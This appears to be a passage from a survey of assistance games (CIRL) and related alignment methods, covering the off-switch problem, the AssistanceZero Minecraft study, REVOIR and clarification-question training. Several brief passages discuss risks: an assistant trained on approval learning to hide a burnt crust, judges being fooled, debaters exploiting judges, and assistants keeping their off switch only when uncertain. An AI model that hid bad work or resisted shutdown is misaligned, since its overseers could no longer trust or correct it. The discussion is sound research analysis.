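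A developer could train a network on thousands of rounds of the +10/−10 game with a simulated human who never errs. A network that estimates its own uncertainty and defers because of it would earn 6 per round, but so would one that has only learned to wait whenever it sees this kind of task. The developer couldn't tell them apart by their scores. On a new kind of task, the first might still defer, but the second could do anything.

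The true reward is also available only in simulation, where developers choose θ. With real people, developers have to use an inferred reward or people's ratings. If they use the ratings as the reward, the assistant is again rewarded for gaining approval, even if the developers call the method an assistance game.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models an assistant that estimates people's preferences with machine learning. It finds that when people are only partly rational, the assistant will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, and it warns developers against learning methods that ignore uncertainty. The uncertainty also has to cover the right things. Carey points out that reasoning exactly about every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers must approximate, and each approximation may rule out something that matters. His faulty robot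 had the correct uncertainty about θ but ignored the human because it assigned no uncertainty to the plus sign.

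## Do assistants trained by assistance games do better in experiments?

Most early tests of assistance games involved about ten possible goals or fewer. Larger tests were difficult because planning with a hidden goal becomes intractable as the problem grows, and because the assistant needs an accurate model of how people will respond to it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that efficient learning algorithms can't guarantee more than about 63% of the best pair's score, but approximate methods may still work well in practice. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues tested how well they work in a building game based on Minecraft.

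### Building a house from a hidden plan

A person and an assistant build a house together in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The person has a blueprint, but the assistant sees only the blocks and the person's actions, and the two can't talk. The pair gains 1 point each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, and loses 1 for each mistake.

The hidden θ is the blueprint, which has about 10<sup>400</sup> possible values. The assistant can still make good guesses because real houses follow common patterns. It needs to know very little about the blueprint to help dig a foundation, but a lot to add the final decorations. The blueprints came from houses people had built in an earlier study, and the test houses never appeared in training.

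Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a simulated human in advance and looked for the assistant's best response to it. This turns the game into a POMDP, much like the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues. The experiment therefore doesn't test the part of CIRL theory in which both players search for the best pair of policies.

### Why trial and error failed

They first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. An agent trained with PPO could easily build a house from a blueprint it was shown, but a PPO-trained assistant that couldn't see the blueprint was no help.

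The likely reason is that the reward was too noisy to learn from. The assistant shares its reward with the human, so its score also depends on the human's actions, which it doesn't control. Even a sensible guess about the house is sometimes wrong and loses a point. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the data is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lower the score, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing.

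Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may then gain by stopping the human from placing a block and placing it itself. The shared reward removes that incentive but makes learning harder.

### Guessing the house, then planning

The paper's method, also called AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman play in Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, which determines the reward and influences what the human does next.

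AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to make four predictions from the history of play: which actions are worth considering, how much reward will follow, what the human will do next, and what the blueprint looks like. The search uses the last of these to estimate the reward of a pair of actions:

$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)\, \hat p(\theta \mid h')$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *h′* is the history with the new actions added, and $\hat p$ is the network's probability estimate for the blueprint. The network predicts a probability for each type of block at each location, so it doesn't have to list 10<sup>400</sup> houses. If it predicts an 80% chance that the blueprint has stone at an empty location, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. At 40%, the same action would lose 0.2 on average, so the assistant may do better to wait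 and watch.

The table shows the averages over 1,000 test houses with a simulated human. An action here means placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well with its search turned off after training, so its lead doesn't come from extra computing time during the game. But a version without memory, given only the current state, built none of the house, as one would expect if the assistant infers the goal from the person's earlier actions.

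### A simulated human who builds like a person

An assistant that works well with a simulated human may fail with a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of human behavior, using recordings of five people building houses over 18 sessions. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions.

Two of the models learned only from the reward, and one was close to Boltzmann-rational. Three copied the recordings by behavioural cloning. The other three used a cloned policy to guide a planner, so that they chose rewarding actions a person might take. The table compares four of the models. The error measures how badly each predicted the actions of people building alone.

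| Human model | Prediction error | House completed alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, roughly Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Cloning | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloning with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted them badly. The cloned model predicted people well but built too slowly, probably because its small errors compounded. The model that combined cloning with planning came close to people on both measures and produced the best assistants. Assistants trained with the reward-only models did worst, which is direct evidence that the field's usual assumption about human rationality can lead to worse assistants in a large task.

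The assistant learned by playing the assistance game with a partner whose behaviour came largely from imitation, so the experiment is only partly a comparison between assistance games and imitation.

### Comparison with imitation and a human expert

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared their assistant with two others, modelled on how developers train language models. For the *pretrained* assistant, they trained a network to predict a builder's next action, using 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprint removed. Like a code-completion tool, this assistant acted only when its prediction had high confidence. For the *fine-tuned* assistant, they trained the same network further to copy the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions.

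The improved simulated human needed 245 actions when working alone, 240 with the pretrained assistant, 241 with the fine-tuned one and 179 with AssistanceZero. AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while the other two assistants each built less than 3%.

Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order and without being told which helper was which. They rated the helpers' overall helpfulness from 1 to 5:

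| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If the assistant built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, but it makes sense for an assistant that treats each action as evidence about the whole blueprint.

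### What the Minecraft study leaves open

The study didn't test an assistant trained with RLHF, so it doesn't show that assistance games beat RLHF, although the paper presents them as an alternative to it. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF for language models usually compares single replies, and that single actions would be hard to judge in Minecraft, where more than half of what an assistant does is walking about. That is a fair objection to comparing single actions, but Christiano and colleagues' original method compared short clips of behaviour, and evaluators could probably have judged a minute of building.

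The fine-tuned assistant was also a weak baseline. It had only nine sessions with the expert to copy, while AssistanceZero practised at length with a simulated partner and received the exact score for every block. Some of AssistanceZero's lead may come from both, and a developer could use them in other ways. PPO had the same practice and scores but still failed, so training in the assistance game wasn't enough on its own to produce a good assistant.

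An exact score is available only because the simulator knows the blueprint. The people in the study also had a blueprint, so they always knew precisely what they wanted, whereas someone planning a real kitchen often doesn't. Both players can see every block, so the assistant has no easy way to hide bad work, and the game can't test the claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive.

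### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how developers might train a chatbot in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and θ would be a task description taken from a large collection. One language model would simulate a person who wants the task done. The assistant would talk to this simulated person without seeing the description, and a second language model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass.

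Because the reward depends on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions early. It would also gain less by fooling the simulated person, since the judge has the task description and scores the result itself. A programming assistant would have a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed, because hidden tests might catch them.

This recipe is a form of RLAIF in which the judge is given the goal and the assistant has to discover it. Giving the judge the goal removes one source of undeserved reward, but the judge can still be fooled, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' RLAIF experiments. The written task description is also a proxy and may leave out things a real user would care about.

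### When a question is worth asking

A more recent method brings the assistance game to language models without any training. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, define a *conversational assistance game*, in which θ is what the user means by an ambiguous request. The reward is the quality of the result minus the cost to the user of reading and writing messages. They argue that existing solvers, including AssistanceZero, can't handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their own method, REVOIR, approximates the solution by prompting a language model at each turn:

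1. The model lists possible meanings of the request and scores how well each fits the conversation, which gives a rough belief *b*.
2. It proposes several questions, imagines how the user would reply under each meaning, and estimates how good its answer would be after each reply.
3. It asks the best question if this is worth more than answering now.

The value of asking is

$$V^{ask}(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^{act}(b') - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{reply})\right]$$

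where *b′* is the belief after the reply, *C* is the cost of a message, and $V^{act}$ is the value of answering. The assistant asks only if $V^{ask}(b)$ is greater than $V^{act}(b)$.

One of the test questions is who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the assistant assigns a 60% probability to the user meaning the older film, and that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" immediately has an expected score of 0.6. Asking which film the user means scores 1 minus a penalty for the extra exchange, so the assistant should ask if that penalty is below 0.4.

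The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. The assistant can then name Gwenn and expect a correction 40% of the time. If each correction costs *k* and leads to the right answer, answering now is worth

$$0.6 + 0.4\,(1-k) = 1 - 0.4k$$

If correcting a wrong answer takes the user the same effort as replying to a question, it is always better for the assistant to answer immediately than to ask first, because the user has to step in only when the assistant guesses wrong.

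### How well it works

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a set of ambiguous questions. One language model both played the user and scored the answers from 0 to 1. They compared REVOIR with ReAct, a common prompting method in which the model writes a short thought and then either asks a question or answers. They also built a variant of REVOIR that values a question by how much it reduces uncertainty, whether or not that improves the answer.

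The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. With the small word budget, the user can read up to 100 words and write up to 50 in each message without penalty. The large budget triples both limits.

| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
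| Reduce uncertainty, small budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| Reduce uncertainty, large budget | 8.18 | 0.529 | 9.25 | 0.556 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.18 | 0.550 | 3.63 | 0.569 |

The methods that ask questions score similarly, and REVOIR's main advantage is that it saves the user time. When users could correct mistakes, it scored about as well as ReAct with less than half as many interruptions on the small budget. On every budget except the smallest, allowing corrections also reduced the total number of times REVOIR's users had to step in, whereas the other methods interrupted users more.

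With larger models, REVOIR's answers were clearly better than ReAct's. Longer reasoning didn't close the gap. As GPT-5.4-mini reasoned for longer, it asked fewer questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

The second benchmark simulates cooking for someone with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only about one eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56.0% of the preferences of users it had not seen. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

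Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher when it answered immediately, with some reasoning, than with any method that asked questions. When asked about Santa, for example, it listed the actors from four versions of the story. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, so the model could score well by covering every meaning, even though a user who wanted one name might find such an answer less useful.

The users were also simulated. Nine people reviewed logged conversations and judged whether the final answer would satisfy the user. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users may therefore need fewer corrections than the simulated ones did.

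### Training models to ask questions

Other researchers directly train models to ask clarifying questions. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model that helps people book hotels, trains and restaurants. An AI judge scored each clarifying question for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The reward didn't depend on whether the booking succeeded.

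| Method | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 25.63% | 8.12 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.78% | 7.32 |
| Direct preference optimization | 45.73% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.17% | 5.82 |

The gain over prompting is large, but direct preference optimization did nearly as well. Acikgoz and colleagues tested the model on the same part of the dataset that supplied the starting material for its training dialogues. They acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize needless questions, so a model could learn to ask too many. An assistance game can avoid this by penalizing each question.

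Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include that charge. Their simulated user knows which meaning of a question is intended, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant can answer directly, cover several meanings in one answer, or ask. It is trained to maximise

$$\text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words in the answer}$$

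where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, and the prompt tells the assistant the values of α and β. This has the structure of an assistance game with the intended meaning as θ, although they call it collaborative self-play.

Berant and colleagues find the sequence of moves that earns the highest average reward over all the meanings of a question, then fine-tune the model on good examples of that sequence. Training on the single conversations with the highest reward would teach the model to guess, because a lucky guess can earn a high reward.

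The trained model, Gemma 2 9B, learned to adjust to the penalties for asking questions. On one set of trivia questions, it asked for clarification in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 18% when each question lost it 20 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same penalties in its prompt, asked more often when it should have asked less, going from 24% to 50%. On ambiguous questions about financial documents, the trained model earned an average reward of 54.3. The untrained model earned 45.5 if it always asked for clarification and 42.4 if it never did.

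### Does the explicit game add anything?

The cleanest evidence that the assistance game helps comes from comparing REVOIR with a variant that only reduces uncertainty. Both use the same prompts and the same kind of belief about what the user means, but REVOIR also uses the game's reward function, so a question has to improve the result to be worth asking. On Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored higher than the variant at every budget when corrections weren't allowed, and usually asked far fewer questions.

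The other results are harder to attribute to the assistance game. AssistanceZero and PPO were both trained on the same assistance game in Minecraft, and only AssistanceZero succeeded, so the improvement came from the learning algorithm. SpeakRL raised task success considerably with an ordinary judged reward and no model of a hidden goal. Berant and colleagues' training works much like an assistance game, but they didn't compare it with RLHF. The results also don't show which approach is best, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures.

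None of the four papers reports a replication of the Minecraft study, a larger trial with real users, or a deployed assistant trained in an assistance game. The three papers on language assistants relied on simulated users for their main results, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe testing with real users as an important next step towards deployment.

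## Is CIRL a rival to the other methods or a framework that contains them?

The Minecraft study compared an assistant trained in an assistance game with assistants trained by imitation, but the two approaches aren't necessarily rivals. A CIRL game is defined only by who knows the goal, what each player can do and the reward they share, which leaves open how either player should behave. Carroll argues that every method in his 2018 survey fits this definition, because each one sets part of the game in advance.

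### Each method as a restricted game

Carroll describes the methods as follows:

- **IRL** has two phases. The human does a task as she normally would while the assistant infers her reward function, and the assistant then acts on what it inferred.
- **IRD** also has two phases, but her only move is to write the proxy reward.
- **Preference learning** has the assistant ask her to compare pairs of clips, chosen to be as informative as possible. It updates its belief about the reward after each answer.
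- **Imitation** has her demonstrate the behaviour she wants. The assistant copies it, on the assumption that this will earn her a high reward.
- **Amplification** has many teaching phases, each a small imitation game about splitting up and reassembling questions. The assistant then answers her questions.
- **Debate** has her ask a question, read the arguments and give a verdict. Carroll treats the verdict as evidence about her values, which helps the assistant to argue better next time.

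Describing a method in CIRL's terms shows where it fails to use help the human is willing to give. Carroll points out that active IRL lets the assistant ask the human questions, which ordinary IRL does not, and that active IRD keeps using her help after she has written the reward.

### What the description leaves open

Almost any interaction between a person and a machine fits the definition of a CIRL game. θ can represent whatever the person wants, her actions can be limited to the signals the machine accepts, and the machine's response can be fixed. An assistant that ignores her and always makes staples is still playing a CIRL game, but playing it badly. We therefore can't predict whether a method will work from the fact that it can be called a CIRL game.

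CIRL becomes informative when it is used to ask whether each player's fixed policy is a best response to the other's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that IRL is the assistant's best response to an expert who ignores the assistant. In the office-supplies game, literal imitation was a far worse response to the same expert. However, the expert can often do better by teaching the assistant than by ignoring it.

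Worst-case planning in IRD isn't a best response either, because the CIRL solution maximises average reward once no more evidence can arrive. The caution makes sense as protection against a bad prior or a wrong human model, but CIRL's solution assumes that both are correct. IRD as originally run therefore includes a safeguard that CIRL, supposedly the more general theory, lacks.

Translating a method into CIRL can also add an assumption. Cloning a person's policy doesn't require assuming that she has a reward function, but modeling it as a CIRL game does. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game can represent uncertainty about *which* utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one. If the objection is right, it is a problem for the CIRL description of imitation, but not for imitation itself.

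Hadfield-Menell made a more modest claim for the theory in an interview with the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), where he presented assistance games as a method of analysis. Such a method can be useful even if it doesn't predict which algorithm will do best. For example, the proof that experts aren't always the best teachers revealed a weakness of IRL without anyone having to build a CIRL assistant.

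### Why debate fits least well

In a CIRL game, the human sees the state of the world and knows the goal, and the assistant has to find out what she wants. In debate, it is the judge who needs information. She may know exactly how much she values paperclips but not know that 20 of the 90 are defective. Carroll himself counts full information among CIRL's particularly strong assumptions about the human.

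Changing what the players can see solves part of this problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define a game in which an informed player observes a hidden state of the world and an uninformed player doesn't. The hidden state need not be a preference, but the human is the informed player. In the partially observable games of Garber, Emmons and their colleagues, each side can know things the other doesn't, so these games can represent a judge who lacks facts.

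The rewards in debate are harder to reconcile with CIRL. Both players in a CIRL game receive the human's true reward, whereas one debater's gain is the other's loss. One could treat the two debaters as parts of a single assistant and the contest as a way of training it, but that assistant serves the judge only if the truth tends to win, which advocates of debate have to show.

A verdict may also give no information about the judge's values. When she confirms that 91 is 7 × 13, she reveals no preference. Her verdict on whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali reveals something about what she wants, so Carroll's reading suits some debates better than others.

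Carroll adds that debate and amplification seem to depend less than CIRL on correct assumptions about people. In CIRL, the assistant uses its model of the human to interpret everything the human does. Debate and amplification are based on the idea that careful human deliberation is the best available guide, and they are meant to create conditions in which people deliberate well.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, assistants that assumed a person already knew her preferences when she was still learning them often did worse than no assistance. A debater can't make that mistake because it doesn't have to infer a person's goal from her verdict, but it still depends on the verdict being right. If a judge always favours long arguments, a CIRL assistant with an accurate model of her can discount her preference for length, while a debater learns to write longer arguments. Debate therefore requires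 less knowledge of the judge's errors than CIRL does, but it needs a more reliable judge.

Carroll's own reservation was that debate and amplification would need much better imitation of people than existed in 2018. Language models, which now serve as both debaters and judges, have since removed much of that obstacle. Experiments with them suggest that a weak judge is the more pressing problem.

### Assistance compared with reward learning

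Before large language models, some researchers imagined aligning AI in two stages. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by one of them, describes a naive version, which was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise the resulting reward.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) argues that an AI system should not separate learning from acting. Its first author, Rohin Shah, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has one module that works out what the person wants and another that acts on the result. An assistant in an assistance game does both jobs together, so its plans can account for what it expects to learn later.

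Both systems can be uncertain about the reward, so uncertainty doesn't distinguish them. Shah notes that the first module can pass a whole probability distribution over reward functions to the second, which can then plan for the average or the worst case.

Assistance reduces to reward learning under two conditions. The game must have two phases, with the assistant learning in the first and acting in the second, when it can no longer ask the human questions. The first phase must also be purely communicative, meaning that nothing done in it advances the task. IRL, IRD and ordinary preference learning all roughly fit this description.

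Shah illustrates what the two-phase version misses with a robot baking a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry, and all three use the same crust. Suppose it is five o'clock and Alice gets home at six. The crust takes an hour, and filling and baking the pie takes another.

| Robot's plan | Pie ready | Chance of the right filling |
|---|---|---|
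| Guess the filling and start now | 7 pm | 1 in 3 |
| Find out what she wants, then start | 8 pm | Certain |
| Make the crust, ask at six, then fill it | 7 pm | Certain |

Only a robot that can treat a future question as one of its steps can choose the last plan. Shah considered letting a two-module system alternate between short periods of learning and acting, and concluded that this doesn't solve the problem. The acting module still doesn't account for the coming answer, so it could still fill the crust with apples at one minute to six.

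An assistant can also skip questions that don't matter. Shah imagines a household robot that asks Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if Martians landed. All three answers would reduce its uncertainty about her reward function. A robot that also plans its own actions can work out that Martians are unlikely to affect those actions, and put off the question until they do. REVOIR uses much the same principle to decide whether to ask.

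Finally, an assistant can learn and help during the same task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the assistant can fetch the mixing bowl. A reward-learning robot would watch her make the whole pie and only help the next time.

Since reward learning is a special case of assistance, the best assistance policy can never do worse than the best reward-learning policy in the same game. This guarantee requires a correct model of Alice and unlimited computing power. Shah says that the paper examined only whether the optimal behaviour is what people want, not how to produce it. Because exact solutions are usually impractical, a two-module system that developers can train may be more useful than a better system that is too hard to train.

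CIRL thus contains reward learning as a description of the problem but competes with it as a design for the assistant. It is less clear whether CIRL also competes with RLHF. *AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but Shah separates how developers train a system from how the trained system acts. He points out that human feedback could train a system to behave like an assistant in an assistance game. For example, people who compared recordings of whole evenings would probably prefer the robot that made the crust and then asked. But because the system would learn from their approval, it could also learn to hide a burnt crust from them.

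### One formula for many kinds of feedback

The formula that Jeon and colleagues apply to almost every kind of feedback unifies the reward-learning methods without a game. In full, the probability that a person makes the choice *c* from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$ is

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

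This is the Boltzmann formula with one addition, the *grounding function* ψ. A reward function *r* scores the robot's behaviour ξ, so it can't directly score a sentence or a button press. The grounding function maps each option to the behaviour it stands for.

| What the person does | Her options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Every path she could have shown | That path |
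| Compares two paths | The two paths | That path |
| Writes a reward function | Every reward function she could have written | The robot's behaviour in training under that reward |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Staying where it is, or finishing its planned path |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | All the paths that fit it, each equally likely |

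Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug and the human switches it off. The robot learns that its route was worse than stopping, but not that the rug was the reason. If she then compares two routes to the same goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal. It can learn about both from a demonstration, because some of the routes she could have shown wouldn't have reached the goal.

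What an instruction means also depends on the options she rejected. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still all day, but someone who wanted that would probably have said so, and the formula accounts for this.

Because every kind of feedback has the same form, a robot can combine them by multiplying:

$$P(c_1, \ldots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

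Each kind of feedback can have its own β. Say the robot starts out 50% sure that a person minds it crossing her rug, and that avoiding the rug is worth 1 point more to her than crossing it if she minds and 1 point less if she doesn't. She carefully compares two routes (β = 2) and picks the one that avoids the rug, which raises the probability that she minds to 88%. Later she hurriedly switches the robot off as it is about to cross (β = 0.5), which raises the probability to 92%. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two choices assumes that they are independent given her true reward. If she mistook the rug for a more delicate one both times, the robot will be too confident.

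Jeon and colleagues also let the robot request whichever kind of feedback it expected to be most informative. In their test environments, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later, for refining its estimate. OpenAI used the same order for InstructGPT. However, a robot that chooses feedback only by how informative it is could still ask for information it will never need.

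*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* points out that a person with several ways to give feedback reveals something by choosing among them. If she switched the robot off when she could have nudged it onto another path, a nudge probably wouldn't have been enough. The paper calls this a *meta-choice*, and it brings the paper's formula close to CIRL. But the person still chooses by the value of the behaviour each option stands for and, unlike a CIRL teacher, doesn't consider what the robot will learn from her choice.

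The formula produces a belief about the reward and leaves the choice of actions to another algorithm, so it unifies the reward-learning methods and little else. It doesn't cover imitation, because cloning a policy doesn't involve inferring a reward. Debate fits poorly too, because the formula would treat the judge's verdict on which claim is true as evidence of which outcome the judge prefers. Jeon and colleagues accept that the formula won't cover every type of feedback.

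### The methods side by side

The table describes the standard version of each method.

| Method | Signal | What it assumes of the human | Who holds the missing knowledge | Does learning continue during use? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Demonstrations | Her actions are also right for the assistant | Human, who knows how to do the task | No | Small errors compound in unfamiliar states |
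| IRL | Demonstrations | She acts nearly optimally | Human, who knows the goal | No | Mistakes a bias for a goal |
| IRD | A written reward | Her reward works where she tested it | Human, who knows the goal | No | Too much caution, or a repeated oversight |
| RLHF | Comparisons | She sees what matters and errs at random | Human, who knows which result is better | Only between training rounds | Overoptimisation and undeserved approval |
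| CIRL | Anything she does | She knows her goal and follows a known rule | Human, who knows the goal | Yes | A wrong human model, or planning that is too hard |
| Amplification | Ways to split questions and combine answers | She does this well with help | Nobody at first; human and copies work it out together | No | Errors compound between levels |
| Debate | Verdicts | She can judge the last step of a dispute | Debaters, who know the flaws in the work | No | Arguments that exploit the judge or hide their errors |

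### Combining the methods

Imitation can supply the human model that CIRL needs, as it did in the Minecraft study. In his TalkRL interview, Shah explains why an assistant can't just practise with a copy of itself instead. In a cooperative game, two copies can develop habits that work perfectly between them but fail with anyone else, and their score won't reflect this failure. Training tends to remove flaws in a competitive game such as Go, because a copy will exploit any it finds.

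Making the partner hostile doesn't solve this. In *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook together, a hostile partner can block the serving counter so that no soup gets through. Shah expects that practice with enough different people would work, but nobody can ask people to play a million rounds. A model trained to imitate recorded human play can play that many, but it is reliable only in situations like those in the recordings. Self-play suits debate better because debate is competitive, but self-play also teaches the debaters to exploit flaws in the judge.

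Debate can in turn help the people whose feedback another method uses. Suppose the person in the office-supplies game has a θ of 0.6 and doesn't know that 20 of the 90 clips are defective. She says she prefers 90 clips to 50 of each, so the assistant infers that θ is above 5/9. A debate then reveals the defects. She now prefers 50 of each to the 70 good clips, which puts θ below 5/7. Given both answers, the assistant's average estimate of θ is about 0.63, so it values the good clips at about 44 points and correctly makes the mixed batch, worth 50. It has to know that she gave her first answer believing all 90 clips worked, or the two answers will seem to conflict.

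Demonstrations and comparisons can also be combined. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* questions why developers of language models use them in separate stages, since both stages fit a model to human data. It proposes *Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback*, which learns one reward and one policy from both kinds of data at once. This also unifies the methods without modeling the interaction as a game, and it leaves the human as a source of data rather than a partner.

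Existing methods can serve as a starting point for solving a CIRL game. The single round of reasoning that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac studied starts from an ordinary IRL assistant, so in the games their proof covers, a developer with a working IRL system could add teaching to it without solving the whole game from scratch.

Carroll mentions *quantilizers*, which choose at random from the top share of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Combining them with imitation limits the damage from a wrong reward. Suppose an assistant draws its candidate actions from a cloned policy and picks at random from the 1% that a learned reward scores highest. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it was under the cloned policy, so if a disastrous action had a probability of one in a million, that probability rises to at most one in 10,000. However, the assistant will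 often pass over the best action it can find, even when the learned reward is right.
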